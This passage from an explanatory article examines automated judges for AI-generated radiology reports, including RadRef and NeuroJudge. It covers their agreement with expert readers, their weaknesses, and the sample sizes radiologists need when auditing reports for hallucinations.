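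The team studied 100 X-rays, each with a radiologist's report and an AI-written one. RadRef's ranking by omissions had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) of 0.295 with the readers' average, compared with 0.386 between the two readers. Both correlations are low and have wide confidence intervals, so the study can't establish that RadRef is nearly as good as a reader.

RadRef also does not account for a finding's side, severity, or change over time. The constructed candidate report describes a moderate right effusion when the patient has a small left one. If the models correctly identified an effusion, RadRef could give the report credit for mentioning it. The invented pneumonia would probably lower the score, but the phrase "unchanged from the prior film" would not affect it.

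RadRef's biggest weakness is that it can misread the X-ray. When the much smaller MedGemma-4B replaced its main image model, RadRef gave the better ReXVal report the higher score only 43.3% of the time. And if the image model and the report writer make the same mistake, the hallucination will raise the report's score. Even with the recommended models, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored below zero, which is worse than a blank report. RadRef may be useful for choosing which drafts to check first, but a low score isn't evidence of a hallucination.

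### NeuroJudge and pairwise comparison

Zhao and colleagues, who developed Neuro-VL, built NeuroJudge to choose the better of two brain imaging reports or declare a tie. It compares both candidates with the radiologist's report, checking which one covers more of the significant findings and makes fewer unsupported claims. Language models sometimes favor whichever text comes first, so NeuroJudge judges each pair four times, alternating the order, and the most common verdict is final.

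The team validated NeuroJudge on 100 MRI and 100 CT studies. Three clinical experts looked at the images and the radiologist's report, then chose between a report by GPT-5 and one by NeuroVFM, an earlier brain imaging model, without knowing which model wrote each. NeuroJudge's tau-b with the experts' average preference was 0.554, while each expert's agreement with the average of the other two was 0.637. The comparison slightly favors NeuroJudge, because an average of three experts is less noisy than an average of two.

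Zhao and colleagues left Neuro-VL's reports out when they validated NeuroJudge. They then used NeuroJudge to compare Neuro-VL with GPT-5.4 on 3,933 studies, and Neuro-VL won 2.4 times as often as it lost. Excluding the reports kept the developers from tuning NeuroJudge to favor Neuro-VL, but it also means that no expert checked NeuroJudge's ratings of the model that mattered most. Neuro-VL was trained on Michigan radiologists' reports, and some of the test references came from the same hospital system, so NeuroJudge might rate its reports higher partly because they resemble those references. The experts could test for this by grading a sample of the Neuro-VL comparisons.

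Pairwise comparison also can't produce a hallucination rate. If both reports contain a fabricated hemorrhage, NeuroJudge still picks a winner or declares a tie.

### When a judge can replace readers

A judge can replace readers for routine comparisons during development, such as choosing between two versions of a model on the same scans. The average over hundreds of reports can be reliable even if many individual judgments are wrong, as long as the mistakes don't favor one version. The mistakes might favor one if one version's reports are much longer or omit more, so developers should have experts check a sample whenever the versions differ in style.

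For most other purposes, a judge can only screen for reports that probably contain errors. Radiologists can then check those reports against the images to see which unsupported findings are fabricated. They should also make the final decision on clinical significance, since even RadMatch was wrong about a quarter of the errors it called significant. To find errors the judge missed, they should grade a sample of the reports it did not flag.

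### How many reports experts should check

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 reports as containing a hallucination. Radiologists then grade a random sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged reports.

| Group | Reports | Graded by radiologists | Hallucination confirmed | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 75 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 100 | 4 | 28 |

An estimated 253 reports contain hallucinations, so the hallucination rate is about 25%, not the 30% that the judge alone would give. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if each report comes from a different patient. Without the judge, radiologists would have to grade about 400 randomly chosen reports instead of 200 to get the same margin.

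In the same check, radiologists who used the judge as a screen and read only the 300 reports it flagged would have found about 225 of the 253 with a hallucination, or 89%. That rate may be high enough for finding examples to improve a model, but not for protecting patients.

About 200 reports is a reasonable starting point for estimating a common type of error. Much smaller samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In the RadMatch audit of 60 studies, the 95% interval for the share of significant calls that radiologists upheld was 65% to 85%, and halving its width would take roughly 240 studies.

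Measuring rare hallucinations requires a larger sample, mainly of unflagged reports. If the radiologists had found no hallucinations in the 100 unflagged reports, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, or 21 of the 700. For a system that hallucinates in only 1% of its reports, that uncertainty would be larger than the rate being measured.

The radiologists should grade the sample without seeing the judge's answers, and two of them should grade at least part of it so that evaluators can measure how well the two agree. Evaluators also need a new sample for each system and type of scan, because a judge that is accurate on short chest X-ray reports may not be accurate on long CT reports.
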